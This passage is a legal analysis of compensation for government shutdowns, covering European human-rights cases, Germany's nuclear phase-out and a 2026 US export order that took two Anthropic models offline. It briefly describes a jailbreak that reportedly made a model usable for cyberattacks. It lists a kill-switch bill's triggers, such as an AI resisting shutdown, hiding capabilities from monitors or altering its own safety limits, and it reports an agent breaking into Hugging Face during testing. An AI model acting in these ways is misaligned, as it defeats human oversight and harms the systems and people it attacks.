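The second ruling, in July 2025, joined two challenges to British sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British and American businessman with links to the oligarch Roman Abramovich. It had also detained the *Phi*, a yacht in London owned by Dalston Projects, a company whose Russian owner was not on the sanctions list. Both challenges failed. The majority gave the government wide latitude on foreign policy and accepted that sanctions work through their combined effect, so ministers did not have to show that any one freeze would change Russia's conduct. Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's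 case because he thought the government had not justified such a severe restriction on one man's freedom.

A minister who closed a data center on security grounds would cite the sanctions ruling, in which the court accepted predictions that nobody could prove. The yacht in that case had been held in dock for 40 months by the date of the judgment. Being offline for that long would cost the example facility $3.6 billion and use up two-thirds of its chips' working lives. The operator would cite *Mott* in reply, and its best argument would be that officials had never worked out what the order would cost the operator. A short written assessment of that cost, and of the alternatives, would therefore protect the minister in court.

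### Closures in the pandemic

The European Court of Human Rights has said little about whether a state must compensate healthy businesses that it shuts in an emergency, even after the closures of 2020. In *Toromag, s.r.o. and Others v. Slovakia* (2022), it declared complaints from Slovak fitness companies inadmissible, so it gave no full judgment on whether Slovakia had treated them fairly.

National courts went further and mostly sided with governments. In Austria, where the Convention has constitutional rank, an older epidemics law entitled closed businesses to compensation for lost earnings. Parliament removed that right for COVID-19 closures in 2020. The Constitutional Court upheld the change that July because the state had offered a large package of other support. But in the same month it struck down a rule that had kept shops larger than 400 square meters closed while letting garden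 centers and hardware stores of any size reopen.

In March 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim by a hotel and restaurant owner who had already received €60,000 in emergency aid. The court held that helping industries through a lockdown was a task for the legislature and that judges should not create a right to payment under the general law of state liability.

Those rulings would help a government that closed every large data center for a few weeks, especially if it offered support. They would be less useful for an order against one site, because the Austrian court accepted the refusal to pay but not the unexplained difference in how shops were treated.

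### Derogation under Article 15

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state depart from some of its obligations in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state must tell the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, what it is doing and why. It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it can never set aside certain protections, such as the ban on torture. A1P1 is not one of these, so a state can depart from it.

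Ten states notified derogations over COVID-19, and some, including Albania, Estonia and Georgia, listed A1P1 among the rights affected. Britain, France, Germany and Italy closed much of their economies without derogating, relying on the room the ordinary rules leave for emergencies.

An AI incident would have to be very serious to qualify as an emergency. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the Court described an emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organized life of the community. One AI system breaking into several hospitals probably falls short, while an attack that disabled a country's electricity grid might qualify. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Court said that a government need not wait for disaster to strike before acting. The case concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after September 11, 2001.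 The Court accepted that an emergency existed but ruled against Britain because the detention policy treated foreigners differently from British citizens who posed the same threat.

A valid derogation would make it easier to defend a closure that was ordered without a hearing or that lasted longer than the ordinary rules allow. It would not give officials powers they lack under national law, and the Court would still review what they did.

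It would also do less to excuse a refusal to pay. Closing a building at midnight may be strictly necessary, but it is hard to see why refusing the owner compensation two years later would be. A government might say that it could not afford to pay everyone after a national catastrophe, as Britain did when it cancelled the Burmah Oil debt. That argument would be weak if only one operator had lost property in the emergency.

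### How much a successful owner receives

An owner must normally go through the national courts first and then apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of their final decision. If the owner wins, the Court declares a breach but cannot cancel the national order. It may also award money, though it sometimes treats the declaration as sufficient.

| Case | State acted | Strasbourg settled the money | Payment for the loss |
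|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm properties | 1956 and 1971 | 1984 | 1 million kronor in total |
| Cattle-head firms | 1996 | 1998 | None, complaint rejected |
| Capital Bank | 1997 | 2005 | None |
| Megadat | 2003 | 2011 | €120,000 |
| Vékony | 2013 | 2015 | €15,000 |

Capital Bank was struck off the company register, and so ceased to exist, seven months before it won its case. In 2004 it had asked the Court to suspend the sale of its business, but the Court refused, and another bank bought the business for one Bulgarian lev and a payment to creditors. Capital Bank had claimed about $14 million plus 10 million leva. The Court awarded €4,000 for legal costs and nothing for the loss, because it could not guess what would have happened if Capital Bank had been able to challenge the decision.

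Megadat claimed €12.5 million, mostly profits it expected from digital television and faster internet. In its 2011 ruling on compensation, the Court noted that the company had done nothing to carry out those plans and would have needed new licenses. Megadat's profit in its last full year was €202,706. The government offered €120,000, about seven months' profit at that rate. Megadat called the sum unacceptably low, but the Court thought it fair and closed the case.

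A ruling may not change the state's behavior quickly either. The Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance, adopted its resolution on Capital Bank in October 2017, almost twelve years after the judgment. In *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Court found that Bulgaria had withdrawn another bank's license without safeguards against arbitrary action. It told Bulgaria to reopen the court review, but added that the review could lead to damages without reversing the closure.

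National courts have wider powers and can act sooner. A British judge can suspend or cancel a minister's order and award damages for a breach of Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 (A1P1). But if an act of Parliament itself requires the breach, the judge can only declare the act incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

### The example facility in Europe

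The table compares the likely results for the 100-megawatt site in the United States with those under A1P1 if the site were in a European country and had the same values and losses. The Court has never decided a data center case, so the European column is an estimate based on the rulings above.

| Order | Under A1P1 | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Off for 30 days, prompt hearing | No breach | No payment |
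| Off for 30 days, no hearing at any stage | Breach, with payment only for losses a hearing would have prevented | Right to a hearing, probably no payment |
| Off permanently, sale allowed, same rule for all operators | Probably no breach | Probably no payment |
| Off permanently, sale allowed, one operator singled out | Perhaps part of a $1 billion loss | Probably no payment |
| Off permanently, no sale or other use | A sum reasonably related to $4.2 billion | Perhaps $1.2 billion, possibly more |
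| Government runs the site for 30 days | Probably some payment | $70–90 million |

If the danger was real and officials listened promptly, the operator would almost certainly lose a challenge to the 30-day order.

If the operator never got a hearing, it could establish a breach under *Capital Bank*, but its compensation would depend on what a hearing would have changed. If officials had traced an attack to the wrong building and the operator could have proved the mistake within six hours, it could claim its losses after that point, about $89 million of the month's $90 million, without asking the judges to speculate. If the dangerous system really was on its machines, it would probably get only a declaration and its legal costs.

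If a permanent order allowed a sale and made every operator stop the same activity, *Pinnacle* would help the government. If the order let competitors carry on, the operator could rely on *Vékony* and *Mott*. It would then have a better claim than in a US court, where losing about a quarter of the property's value would rarely be enough to win compensation.

If the order forbids any sale or other use, the operator could argue that it has effectively lost its property. Unlike the US total-loss rule, A1P1 does not distinguish land from movable goods, so the chips would count as fully as the building. The government would answer that the Convention lets states remove dangerous things from use, as Britain did with the schoolbook in *Handyside*. This argument would be weak for ordinary chips that could safely process bank records. The operator might still receive less than $4.2 billion, because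 since *James and Others v. United Kingdom* (1986) the Court has allowed states to pay less than market value when they pursue a broad public aim.

US law is more generous when the government physically takes over the site. It would require a month's rent, while Strasbourg has no rule that possession alone requires payment. In *Air Canada v. United Kingdom* (1995), customs officers seized an airliner that had carried cannabis and returned it the same day for £50,000. The Court classed the seizure and the payment as a control of use and found no breach. A government that used the site for its own work would find it harder to refuse payment, since it would have gained a month of computing, but the amount would depend on fair balance.

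A1P1 therefore largely avoids the problem that Justice Harlan raised about the wartime gold mines, where payment depended on whether officials took possession. Under A1P1, occupying the mines and ordering them to stop work would probably both count as a control of use. Judges would consider the same facts either way, including how long the closure lasted and whether one industry had carried the cost. The owners would have had a better chance of a hearing on those facts, but no guarantee of payment.

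## Germany's nuclear plants after Fukushima

Germany's nuclear phase-out involved property on the scale of the example facility, unlike any of the Strasbourg cases. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors offline for three months, and that summer parliament closed them permanently. The energy companies challenged both measures. They could not stop the phase-out, but the courts found fault with how the state carried it out, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

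### The order to Biblis

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, and three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a moratorium on older German reactors. The states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf, so they had to issue the shutdown orders. On March 18 the environment ministry of Hesse told RWE, one of Germany's four big energy companies, to shut down reactor A at its Biblis plant for three months. It also forbade RWE to restart reactor B, which was off for maintenance.

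The ministry did not give RWE a proper hearing before issuing the orders, which Hesse's parliament later investigated. According to the inquiry's report (Hessischer Landtag, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1*, 2016), the ministry's own specialists raised legal objections while the orders were being drafted. The report also covers a political assurance that the federal government would bear the liability if the companies sued.

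RWE sued on April 1. In Germany such a suit normally suspends the order unless the authority orders immediate effect, but RWE left reactor A off. When the three months ended in June, RWE asked the court to declare that the orders had been unlawful. The court agreed to decide the question because RWE seriously intended to sue for damages and its damages claim was not plainly hopeless.

On February 27, 2013, Hesse's Higher Administrative Court ruled for RWE on two independent grounds. The ministry had not given RWE a hearing, and the orders were wrong in substance because the conditions in the Atomic Energy Act were not met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly and the closure was disproportionate. Soon after the orders, the Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, had also thought they were probably unlawful. It argued that the authorities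 had not made the finding of danger the act required for any of the seven reactors, and that they could not replace that finding by merely asserting that a suspicion of danger was enough.

The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal on December 20, 2013. The procedural ground was enough to decide the case, because the orders were "formally unlawful" without a hearing, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

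Hesse could easily have avoided this defeat. Reactor B was already due to stay off until May 22, so officials could have waited weeks for RWE's reply without added risk. Reactor A was running, but the four days between the announcement and the order were enough time to ask for a short written answer. German law also lets an authority make up for a missed hearing during the court case, but according to the inquiry report, Hesse did not do so.

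### The damages claims

The ruling awarded RWE no money but cleared the way for a separate suit, in which RWE claimed about €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. The maintenance schedule weakened that claim. RWE could have lost at most four weeks of reactor B's output because of the order, and reactor A was due to stop for a long overhaul on June 17, one day before the order expired.

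EnBW, another of the four companies, claimed €261 million for the closure of two of its reactors and lost. The judge said the company had failed to use "all legal means available" to avert its losses immediately, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. In an April 2011 press release, EnBW had doubted the moratorium's legality but said it would not go to court. RWE was the only company that had challenged the orders, Power Magazine reported.

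An operator in Germany therefore has to sue promptly if it wants damages later, whereas the American landlords in *Darby* kept their claim after waiting almost a year.

### Why the phase-out was not an expropriation

Germany had already decided to abandon nuclear power before Fukushima. A 2002 law, which implemented an agreement with the companies, let each plant generate a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. The companies could transfer unused amounts to newer plants, and the law set no end date. In late 2010 a new government granted the reactors much larger amounts, which extended their lives by about 12 years on average. A law of August 2011 cancelled that extension and gave every reactor a fixed closing date. Eight reactors immediately lost their permission to operate.

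E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The power companies put their total losses at about €19 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) held that the law was not an expropriation. Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, always requires compensation for an expropriation. But the court held that the state expropriates property only when it takes ownership away and acquires the property for itself or someone else. A restriction on use is not an expropriation, even if it makes the property worthless. The judges reasoned that a state often takes property away because it is harmful or tainted, as with dangerous dogs, criminals' profits or evidence, and has no interest in owning it. They thought that treating every such measure as an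 expropriation would leave parliament too little room to balance private and public interests.

Because German law emphasizes acquisition, it is close to the American gold-mine ruling and has no equivalent of the *Lucas* total-loss rule. A law that restricts use must still be proportionate, which sometimes requires it to provide payment or some other relief. In assessing proportionality, judges consider how far the owner is responsible for the problem. An owner must challenge a disproportionate restriction itself rather than accept it and claim money.

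The companies argued that parliament had acted irrationally because Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German reactors. The court agreed that it had revealed none, but did not find parliament's decision irrational. It reasoned that the decision to tolerate the risk of a very unlikely but potentially catastrophic accident depends heavily on politics and public acceptance, so parliament may change its mind. It also warned that a shift in public values alone will often not justify a sudden reversal that devalues protected investments.

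### The promises that cost money

The cancelled extension was by far the largest loss, at more than 1,800 terawatt-hours of electricity. A large reactor generates about ten terawatt-hours a year. The court required no compensation for the cancelled extension. The companies had given nothing in return for it. It was a political decision about energy policy and had been in force for only three months when the moratorium began.

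Parliament had granted the 2002 electricity allocations to compensate the companies for losing their unlimited right to operate, and the government had promised that the plants could run undisturbed until they used them up. The fixed closing dates broke that promise for two companies. Vattenfall could no longer generate about 46 terawatt-hours, or 30 percent of its original allocation. RWE lost between 36 and 42 terawatt-hours, mostly from the allocation for its Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had already closed. The state had granted that allocation so that RWE would drop a damages suit. E.ON and EnBW had more time than they needed to use up their allocations.

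Krümmel, a plant that Vattenfall shared with E.ON, had to close after about 27 years, while the law gave the other plants roughly the 32 years on which the 2002 agreement was based. The judges could see no good reason for the difference, and nobody had identified a current safety defect at Krümmel that explained it. Letting RWE and Vattenfall use their electricity allocations would also have done little harm to the phase-out. The lost output equaled about eight and a half years of one reactor's production, compared with roughly 262 reactor-years allocated in 2002.

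The court also protected investments that companies had made in their plants because of the 2010 extension, but only those made between October 28, 2010, when parliament passed the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Companies that invested earlier, based on a coalition agreement or a draft bill, did so at their own risk. Public debate about whether the extension was constitutional did not weaken the companies' right to rely on it.

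The 2011 law stayed in force, but the court gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to fix it by allowing longer operation, ensuring the companies could sell their unused electricity allowances on reasonable terms, or paying compensation. Compensation had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of what the companies had lost.

### Why a Swedish state company could sue

The Swedish state owns all of Vattenfall. Companies that a German government owns cannot normally invoke the constitutional right to property, because the constitution protects people against the state, and the state cannot both hold that right and be bound by it. The judges made an exception for Vattenfall because Sweden has no public power in Germany and because, without a constitutional complaint, the company could not have challenged the law at all, though its private competitors could. Excluding Vattenfall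 would also have been hard to reconcile with its parent company's freedom under EU law to do business in other member states.

The court noted that Vattenfall could at least arguably claim a violation of A1P1, and that Article 13 of the Convention gives anyone with an arguable claim the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. It left open how far the Strasbourg court's case law on state-controlled companies applies in Germany. A1P1 therefore helped Vattenfall get its case heard, but the court judged the phase-out itself under the German constitution.

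The exception covers companies owned by an EU member state. If a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owned the example facility and put it in Germany, the fund could not rely on the EU part of this reasoning, and its right to bring a complaint would be uncertain.

### A failed repair and a settlement

Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018, just after the deadline. It was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or stated in a binding way that no approval was needed. The government had only an informal letter from Commission officials, but announced that the law was in force. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) held that the letter was not binding and that the law had therefore never taken effect.

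They added that the law would have been inadequate anyway. It required the companies to try to sell their unused amounts on adequate terms before they could claim compensation, without telling them which terms counted as adequate. A company could accept a poor price or risk getting nothing. Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020) called the government's defeat avoidable and predictable, since experts had criticized the bill at the committee hearing.

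In March 2021 the government and the four companies signed a contract, and a new law put it into effect. The price for lost electricity was €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which the contract, Bundesumweltministerium's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), describes as derived from current market conditions. The ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gives the following breakdown of the money.

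| Company | For lost electricity | For devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

The payments were for about 74 terawatt-hours, roughly 4 percent of the production the companies lost, counting the cancelled extension. None of the money was for the three-month moratorium. The companies received about 13 percent of the €19 billion they had claimed.

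The companies had obtained favorable rulings in 2013, 2016 and 2020, but they were not paid until ten years after the closures. A reactor company can survive that wait, but the example facility would have worn out two sets of chips in that time.

### The arbitration

Unlike its German competitors, Vattenfall could also sue Germany as a foreign investor under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investment in energy. It brought that case in 2012 and claimed about €4.6 billion (Wilhelm and Grittmann, 2016). Arbitrators working under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, heard the claims in October 2016. They never issued an award, because the 2021 contract required the companies to end all pending cases and waive further ones.

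It is hard to tell how much the arbitration added to Vattenfall's payment. The company received less than a third of what it had claimed in arbitration, and the formula in the contract follows the constitutional rulings. But the contract ended both cases, so the government was also paying to avoid the risk of a much larger award.

A Swedish company would have more trouble repeating this. Six months after the settlement, the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between a member state and an investor from another member state. The treaty also covers only energy, so a foreign AI company would need protection under a different investment treaty.

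### A data center under the German rulings

If German officials ordered the example facility offline for 30 days without first hearing from the operator, the Biblis rulings would make the order vulnerable to legal challenge even if the danger seemed serious. The operator would have to sue at once to keep its claim to the $90 million. The officials' best defense would be that waiting even a few hours was too dangerous, which Hesse could not plausibly argue about a reactor that was already off.

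A permanent closure would not be an expropriation, even if the order forbade any sale or other use, because the state would acquire nothing. The operator's claim would depend largely on what the state had promised. Suppose parliament guaranteed the site ten years of operation to attract AI companies, the operator spent $400 million on an expansion over the next four months, and parliament then reversed itself. The operator could probably claim most of the $400 million, less what it could recover by selling the equipment, but not ten years of profits. It could also claim for the lost years if it had given something in return for the guarantee, such as closing an older site.

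Germany's reactors had licenses and statutory allowances, so the judges could count the gigawatt-hours the state had promised and then withdrawn. Most data centers have no such guarantee. An AI operator might have a subsidy, a lease of public land or a grid connection, but it would have to persuade a court that one of these amounted to an assurance that it could keep running.

The companies also could not move their reactors, so closing a plant ended the risk of a meltdown during operation there. An AI model's weights can be moved out of a building within an hour. That gives officials a better reason to act before a hearing than Hesse had, but it also makes closing one building less likely to end the risk.

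Germany's Constitutional Court gave parliament unusually wide latitude over nuclear power because it regarded the technology as high-risk, with extreme possible damage and no settled place to store its waste. A government could ask for the same latitude over the most capable AI models, though it would have a weaker case for closing a data center that mostly runs harmless work for 200 customers. Germany had regulated nuclear power since 1959, which helped RWE. The Atomic Energy Act set conditions for an emergency closure, so the judges in Hesse could find that the ministry had not met them. A court reviewing an order against an AI system would have little comparable law or safety data to test the order against, and might therefore defer to the officials.

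## The 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and the proposed shutdown laws

When the US Commerce Department forced two AI models offline in June 2026, it had no equivalent of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, so it used its export control powers. Lawmakers in Washington and London are now debating shutdown powers specific to AI.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners that defend computer networks could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The government learned of their report.

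At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

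American customers could lawfully have kept access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved US organizations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

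### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

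Anthropic said that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested the Amazon findings on eight other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report contained one working demonstration of an attack, and all eight models could reproduce it, including some much weaker than Fable 5.

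Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test, while the government made its case mostly in private. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company's point in an open letter. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

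### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after the company agreed to detect security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, according to DW. In his June 26 letter, he had reserved the right to change the license terms if circumstances changed (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

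The computing is property, and the government would normally have to buy it. If officials had demanded it as a condition of lifting the order, Anthropic might have relied on *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). In that case, the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot demand land or money in return for a building permit unless the demand relates to the project's harm and is roughly proportional to it. But courts have mostly limited that rule to land, and Anthropic presented its commitments as partly existing work and partly its own proposals.

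### Is remote use an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, usually restricts goods by publishing rules. It can act faster by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter with two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows such letters when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

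Neither ground fits an order against every foreigner very well. The regulation depends on the country and the use, so a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer are different cases. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had done the interagency review and given the public notice that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

The main dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives answers and never sees the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access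 Security Act to bring such access under the controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's first reply is that access may eventually give away the technology, because a rival can question a model many thousands of times and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the government's argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the bureau does not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

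Rozenshtein considers the other reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a tool to attack networks. That could justify controls on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. The government's best argument was about Anthropic's foreign employees who could reach the weights, because the weights plainly are the technology. An order limited to those employees would have left Fable 5 on sale.

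### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its software team included Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The company dropped the case once access returned, and no judge ruled on the order (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

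Even if the models had stayed off, Legion would have had to show that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Challengers to export-control decisions are limited to those grounds because Congress exempted the decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts normally review what agencies do.

Legion did not seek compensation, and probably would not have won it, because its contract to use Fable 5 put it in the same position as the steel buyer in *Omnia*. Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit, and nobody is known to have claimed payment for the 19 days. The deadline for such a claim is June 2032.

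### Mitchell Arms and lost permission to trade

The government would cite *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) against a compensation claim from Anthropic. Mitchell Arms had federal permits to import semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia. In 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms suspended and then revoked the permits because it had decided that such rifles did not meet the import law's requirement that guns be suitable for sport. The company sued over its lost sales.

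The Federal Circuit refused compensation. The government had blocked the import and sale of the company's rifles in the United States but had left the company in control of them. The company could hope to sell them there only because of the permits, and it had chosen to enter a business that the government controlled. It therefore had no property right for the government to take, and the court did not need to weigh the *Penn Central* factors.

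Later panels have followed *Mitchell Arms*. In *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit overturned an award of about $37 million to the owner of a large trawler whose fishing permits Congress had cancelled. The principle is older than *Mitchell Arms*. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about low-grade tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has "a vested right to trade with foreign nations".

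Anthropic could point out that Mitchell Arms had needed permission from the beginning, while Anthropic had needed none until 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and the bureau itself had published opinions that remote access was not an export. That difference would help Anthropic's argument about its expectations, but it might not be enough. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit found no taking when President Reagan's 1986 sanctions ended engineers' jobs in Libya, even though they had not needed a permit for those jobs before the sanctions.

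Anthropic has a better argument about its domestic sales, because it needed no permission to sell to Americans. The government would reply that the order did not restrict those sales, and that Anthropic lost them because it could not tell which users were American. Anthropic would answer that officials who allow perhaps 90 minutes for compliance should expect a company to switch everything off. Anthropic's answer seems stronger on the facts reported, but no court has decided a similar case.

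Even then, Anthropic would have to pass the *Penn Central* test. A 19-day order would cost the developer of the hypothetical $65 million model about $6.3 million, or 10 percent of the model's value, which is far less than owners who win these cases have usually lost. A year-long order would destroy the entire $65 million. If half of the customers were foreign, half of the claim would probably fail under *Mitchell Arms*, leaving at most $32.5 million. Under the eviction ruling in *Darby*, the developer would not necessarily lose that claim if the order turned out to exceed the department's powers.

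### Was the procedure fair?

Anthropic knew before the letter arrived that officials were worried, because the two sides had been talking, but it did not receive written reasons. Under *Ralls*, an owner should normally see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it before losing property.

The government could rely on the emergency exception for the first evening, because anyone who learned the jailbreak could have used it at once. It would have more trouble defending the following two weeks. Anthropic had no fixed date for a decision, no published test to meet and nobody to appeal to except the officials who had issued the order. It got its models back through private negotiation, which was fairly quick for a company with lawyers, engineers and access to the cabinet but might have taken a small developer longer.

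*Mitchell Arms* could also defeat the procedural claim. If foreign sales are not property, the government owes no hearing before stopping them. Anthropic would have to rely on its ownership of the models and its contracts with Americans, much as Ralls relied on its ownership of the wind farms.

A hearing could have been useful here because the central question, whether other models on the market produced the same results, was factual and engineers could have checked it quickly. If they did, the order did little to stop attackers, who could switch to another model. The case is therefore closer to the California ruling on the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, where a conversation would have exposed the mistake, than to the Washington ruling.

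The Atlantic Council proposes that an agency make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a shutdown and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Any order would expire after 30 days without new evidence. That limit would not have affected the June order, which Lutnick lifted after 18 days, but the written finding might have. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, would go further and require the government to show that the dangerous capability is not already available in open or foreign models. She also notes that Mythos 5 was restored for roughly 100 vetted institutions, which shows that officials had a narrower option than a worldwide ban.

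### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability.

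The trigger is narrow. In the text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
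- the system hides a capability, intention or action from whoever monitors it
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

The bill does not count incidents during safety testing. The secretary probably could not have issued the June order under it, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by probing the safeguards and no attack followed. The exclusion might also cover a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, in which an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer a test, but the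 bill is unclear on this.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary can choose between suspending one account, cutting off all users and shutting the system down. The proportionality requirement would give an owner a specific ground for challenging a full shutdown in court, because closing the whole example facility costs its operator 200 times as much as stopping one average customer.

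The bill requires the company to preserve the model weights and the records of what the system did, so it gives officials no basis for deleting a model. Preservation also protects the evidence both sides would need at a later hearing. Officials can inspect the site to check compliance, and the bill exempts nonpublic information that a company submits from disclosure under public-records laws. Under *Monsanto*, a statutory promise of confidentiality would strengthen a claim for compensation if the government later published a trade secret.

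A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and a request that gets no response in that time is denied. A company that uses the full 48 hours could therefore spend a week under the order without getting a response. It might also need more than two days to find out what its system had done. The bill does not require the secretary to disclose evidence or hold a hearing, though the Constitution would probably require some disclosure and some kind of hearing.

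The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but the 60-day deadline runs from the order, not from the refusal. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending an order while it considers the case. But the bill sets no end date for an order, whereas the strip-mining orders in *Hodel* expired after 30 days unless the government had held a hearing.

Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company with less than $7.3 billion in annual sales would pay more under the top fine than it earned by staying open. A larger company might be able to afford the fine, but the secretary could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order. The bill guarantees a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown.

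It contains nothing about compensation. An owner could still sue, since the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a claim for payment survives unless Congress clearly withdraws it. The owner would have the same claim as under any other order, which is usually a weak *Penn Central* claim for a company that keeps its weights and its computers.

### The owner of the building

H.R. 9917 applies to companies that run a covered AI system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary can update these definitions by rule.

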